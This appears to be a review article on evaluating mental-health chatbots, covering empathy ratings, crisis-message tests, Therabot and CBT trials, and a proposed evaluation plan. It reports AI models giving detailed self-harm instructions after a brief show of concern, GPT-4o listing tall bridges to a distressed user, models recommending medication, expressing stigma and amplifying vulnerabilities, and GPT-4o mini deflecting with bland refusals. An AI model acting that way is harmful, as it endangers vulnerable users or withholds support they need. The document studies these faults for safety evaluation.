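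| Source of answers | Empathy (1 to 5) | Overall quality (1 to 5) | Flagged for medical advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.22 | 4.29 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 3.37 | 3.28 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.76 | 3.26 | 8 |
| Therapists on the forum | 2.72 | 2.60 | 17 |

The last column counts guidance that only a licensed professional should give. Llama 3.3 had the highest empathy rating, but the professionals flagged its answers twice as often as GPT-4's. They flagged the therapists' answers most often, although the therapists were licensed to give such advice. An answer's empathy rating was therefore a poor guide to whether it would be flagged. In the interview *Can AI be your therapist?* (2026), Liu similarly says that high overall ratings did not necessarily mean low safety risks.

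In the second part of the study, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions, each designed to provoke one of six faults. Five other practitioners checked the replies from nine models. These are the results for three generations of OpenAI's models:

| Fault | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a specific medication | 5 | 0 | 47 |
| Suggests a therapy technique | 20 | 20 | 85 |
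| Speculates about symptoms | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Is judgemental | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Is apathetic | 70 | 20 | 15 |
| Makes unsupported assumptions | 40 | 35 | 15 |

GPT-5 was much less apathetic and judgemental than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which would improve its score on a test of warmth. But GPT-5 also recommended medication and therapy techniques far more often. Each figure is based on only about 20 replies to questions designed to provoke problematic answers, so the table doesn't show how often these faults occur in ordinary use.

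Some of these are faults only in certain roles. Li and colleagues count suggesting a therapy technique as overstepping, whereas Baldo and colleagues treat the shortage of skill teaching as a gap. They can both be right, because a therapy chatbot that has assessed someone with panic attacks ought to teach them ways to cope, but a general chatbot answering a single post knows too little about the person to choose a treatment.

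LLM judges were poor at finding the faults. Eight of them agreed with the professionals' verdicts 63 to 74 per cent of the time. Averaged over the nine models, the targeted fault appeared in about 26 per cent of replies, so a judge that never reported a fault would have agreed with the professionals about 74 per cent of the time. The best judge's F1 was 0.50. Newer judges with a more detailed rubric did better at spotting endorsement.

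### Messages from people in crisis

The largest of these tests, from *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026), covers crises. The team collected about 239,000 messages from 12 public datasets and sampled 2,046 for testing. GPT-4o mini sorted them into "no crisis" or one of six kinds of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm and violent thoughts. The team dropped two messages that the model couldn't label consistently.

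Five models then answered each message three times. GPT-4o mini graded the 30,660 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that the team's psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience helped write.

| Model | Average grade | Harmful, all messages (%) | Harmful, self-harm messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.26 | 1.2 or less |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51 | 1.92 |
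| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79 | 17.51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80 | 4.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.47 | 2.88 |

Grok 4 Fast had a higher average grade than GPT-4o mini but gave harmful replies six times as often. GPT-4o mini lost marks for bland replies in which it apologised, said it couldn't help and recommended a professional. The averages also hide harmful replies because about 60 per cent of the messages showed no crisis.

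Some of the worst replies from Grok and Llama began with a warning or a brief expression of concern, then gave detailed instructions for the harmful act. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues call this an "illusion of empathy". An annotator using EPITOME could credit the opening for showing concern, and the manual has no scale for penalising the instructions that follow.

All five models struggled when people hinted at a crisis or asked for information without saying why. A model could classify a message as a sign of crisis, yet answer the same message as if it were a neutral factual question. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on newer research that similarly found chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. A model's ability to recognise that someone is at risk of suicide therefore doesn't show that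 it will respond well to them.

The lowest rates are uncertain because they depend on the LLM judge. In 84 per cent of cases, its grade was within one point of an expert's, while the two experts were that close to each other in 95 per cent. GPT-5 nano's rate of 0.26 per cent is about 16 replies out of 6,132, so a few misjudged replies would change it noticeably. It would be safer to have people read every reply near the bottom of the scale.

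Even a low rate of harmful replies can matter in a widely used service. GPT-5 nano gave harmful replies to 0.35 per cent of messages about suicidal thoughts, which would mean 350 harmful replies to 100,000 such messages. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore don't treat low rates as evidence of clinical readiness. They tested only one message at a time, so their results can't show what happens when a crisis emerges over a long conversation.

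### What trials have found

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, built at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to use Therabot or join a waiting list. After four weeks, people with depression had improved on a 27-point scale by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Symptoms in the other two groups also improved more with Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental-health professional.

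Comparing Therabot with a waiting list accounts for people who would have recovered anyway, but not for the attention and hope that come with any new treatment. Someone told to wait may also put off looking for other help. So the trial is good evidence that using Therabot was better than waiting, but weaker evidence that its therapeutic content was the reason. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when they saw a safety concern or an inappropriate reply, so the results may not apply to an unsupervised chatbot.

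Reviews suggest that CBT chatbots modestly reduce depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that depression was 0.40 standard deviations lower with a chatbot than in the control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, about 66 per cent of chatbot users would be less depressed than the average person in a control group. Eight studies with 1,161 participants found practically no effect on anxiety (0.03 standard deviations). *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, also found consistent short-term improvements in depression and mixed results for anxiety.

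Some of these chatbots follow scripts instead of generating replies. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, note that few studies compare the two kinds directly, so results for one may not hold for the other.

Recent trials have begun to use more demanding comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. This design can help separate the benefit of a specialised product from that of talking to any capable chatbot. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, focused on how much people engage with treatment. Engagement is useful to know about, but it is not the same as getting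 better. McFadyen and Habicht's team includes employees of Limbic, which makes a therapy app.

Many services also combine software with people, so any benefit comes from the whole service, not the model alone. PsyPost's *conversational ai shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* describes a study in which 336 students used one such service, Kai, for 12 weeks. Kai passes safety concerns to a human when necessary.

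Researchers could test whether a chatbot's empathy matters by randomly assigning people to two versions of it with the same techniques and safeguards but different empathy scores. If both groups improved equally, the score would be a poor guide to which version to release. Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list can't show whether its empathy matters.

### Evidence of harm

Researchers know more about what chatbots can do wrong than about how often they do it. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review by Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others that identified 22 types of mental-health harm in 119 papers. The reviewers concluded that it was still unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur and how much they affect users.

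Chatbots have given unsafe replies in several tests. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, collects published examples for the website of an app called veisund. In one, GPT-4o listed tall bridges for someone who had just lost their job. In another, none of 29 mental-health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) reports an evaluation of 810 conversations in which chatbots frequently amplified people's psychological vulnerabilities.

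Stigma is easier to overlook. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions such as how willing the models would be to work closely with the person. The models expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. A benchmark made up mostly of sad posts wouldn't reveal this, because a model could respond kindly to every post and still express stigma towards people with other conditions.

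These studies show what models wrote under test conditions, but they rarely follow people to see what happened next. Lawsuits and news reports about individual deaths concern real outcomes, though a legal complaint contains allegations rather than findings. A chat log may prove that a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves but leave it unclear whether they would have done so anyway. Developers should investigate such cases urgently and use them to design tests, but the cases can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

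### A cheap first test

The best argument for empathy benchmarks is that coldness is a real fault and labels are an inexpensive way to find it. When Li and colleagues analysed Gemini 1.5 Pro's worst answers, lack of empathy was the most common problem, appearing in 44 per cent of them. A developer would want to catch that before asking clinicians to spend time on the model.

Grading with an LLM saves a lot of time. The professionals in that study took a median of 82 minutes to grade 20 answers, or about four minutes each. At that pace, grading 10,000 answers once would take more than 680 hours. An LLM can grade them with little human time, then repeat the job whenever the developer changes the model being tested.

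For screening or monitoring, a low score is more informative than a high one. It can rule out a candidate model, or prompt someone to read the replies after an update. A high score only means the model is worth testing further. A developer monitoring a chatbot should keep the judge and prompt fixed, adjust for reply length, and regularly compare the grades with those of human raters. Otherwise, the developer could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the chatbot.

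Other inexpensive tests can cover more than empathy. For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected 610 mental-health conversations from OpenAI's general health benchmark, which grades replies against physician-written criteria. Running this kind of test alongside an empathy test would help a developer notice when an update makes a chatbot warmer but its advice worse.

### An evaluation for everyday emotional support

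Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot for adults who want everyday emotional support, such as the bereaved poster with the promotion. The company doesn't offer treatment, but some of its users will be seriously ill or in danger. A suitable evaluation would start with tests that put nobody at risk.

To test multi-turn conversations, the company could start with simulated users, then move to consenting adults who return for several sessions. Trained raters would read whole conversations and check whether the chatbot retains important information, corrects its misunderstandings, repeats itself or endorses guesses about other people. Automated tools can help. *MindEval* (2025) evaluates models over multi-turn therapy conversations, and TherapyGym, built by Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, grades both CBT technique and safety. For this role, the company would need the safety grades more than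 the CBT grades.

Crisis test cases should include direct statements, hints, requests for information and crises that emerge only after many turns. Clinicians should grade the results, as they did for *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk conversations. The test should also include ordinary grief, because a chatbot that answers every sad message with a hotline number would be useless to someone who is grieving.

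The number of cases limits what the company can claim. If a chatbot gives no harmful replies in *n* independent cases, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 cases without a harmful reply. That result would apply only to the kinds of case tested.

Seekers would rate how well the chatbot understood them, right after the conversation and again a day later, and say what it got wrong. A random half could talk to an existing chatbot instead, without knowing which one they had, so that general politeness would raise both groups' ratings equally.

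**Clinical outcomes.** A randomised trial would follow participants for several months and compare the new chatbot with the existing one. It would measure depression, anxiety and loneliness, as well as contact with friends and use of professional help. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and the other numbers are chosen to give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. If *d* is 0.2, the trial needs 392 people per group. The researchers should also report how many people in each group got worse, since a group can improve on average even if some of its members get worse.

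The company should decide in advance which subgroups to examine, such as older users, people writing in a second language and people with a history of psychosis. A subgroup that makes up a tenth of the trial would have only about 39 people on each side, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 0.63 standard deviations. The company would need to recruit extra participants from the groups it is most worried about, or tell users that it has little evidence for those groups.

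After release, staff would monitor the model by reading, with users' consent, a random sample of conversations and any that software or users had flagged. The random sample could catch harmful replies that nobody flagged, but it is too weak to rely on alone for rare harms. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contained a harmful reply, a random sample of 500 would contain none about 61 per cent of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰).

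The company should repeat the crisis tests after every change to the model, because faults can shift sharply between versions, as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Before release, it should decide what rate of harm would make it withdraw the chatbot, and give someone outside the product team the authority to withdraw it.
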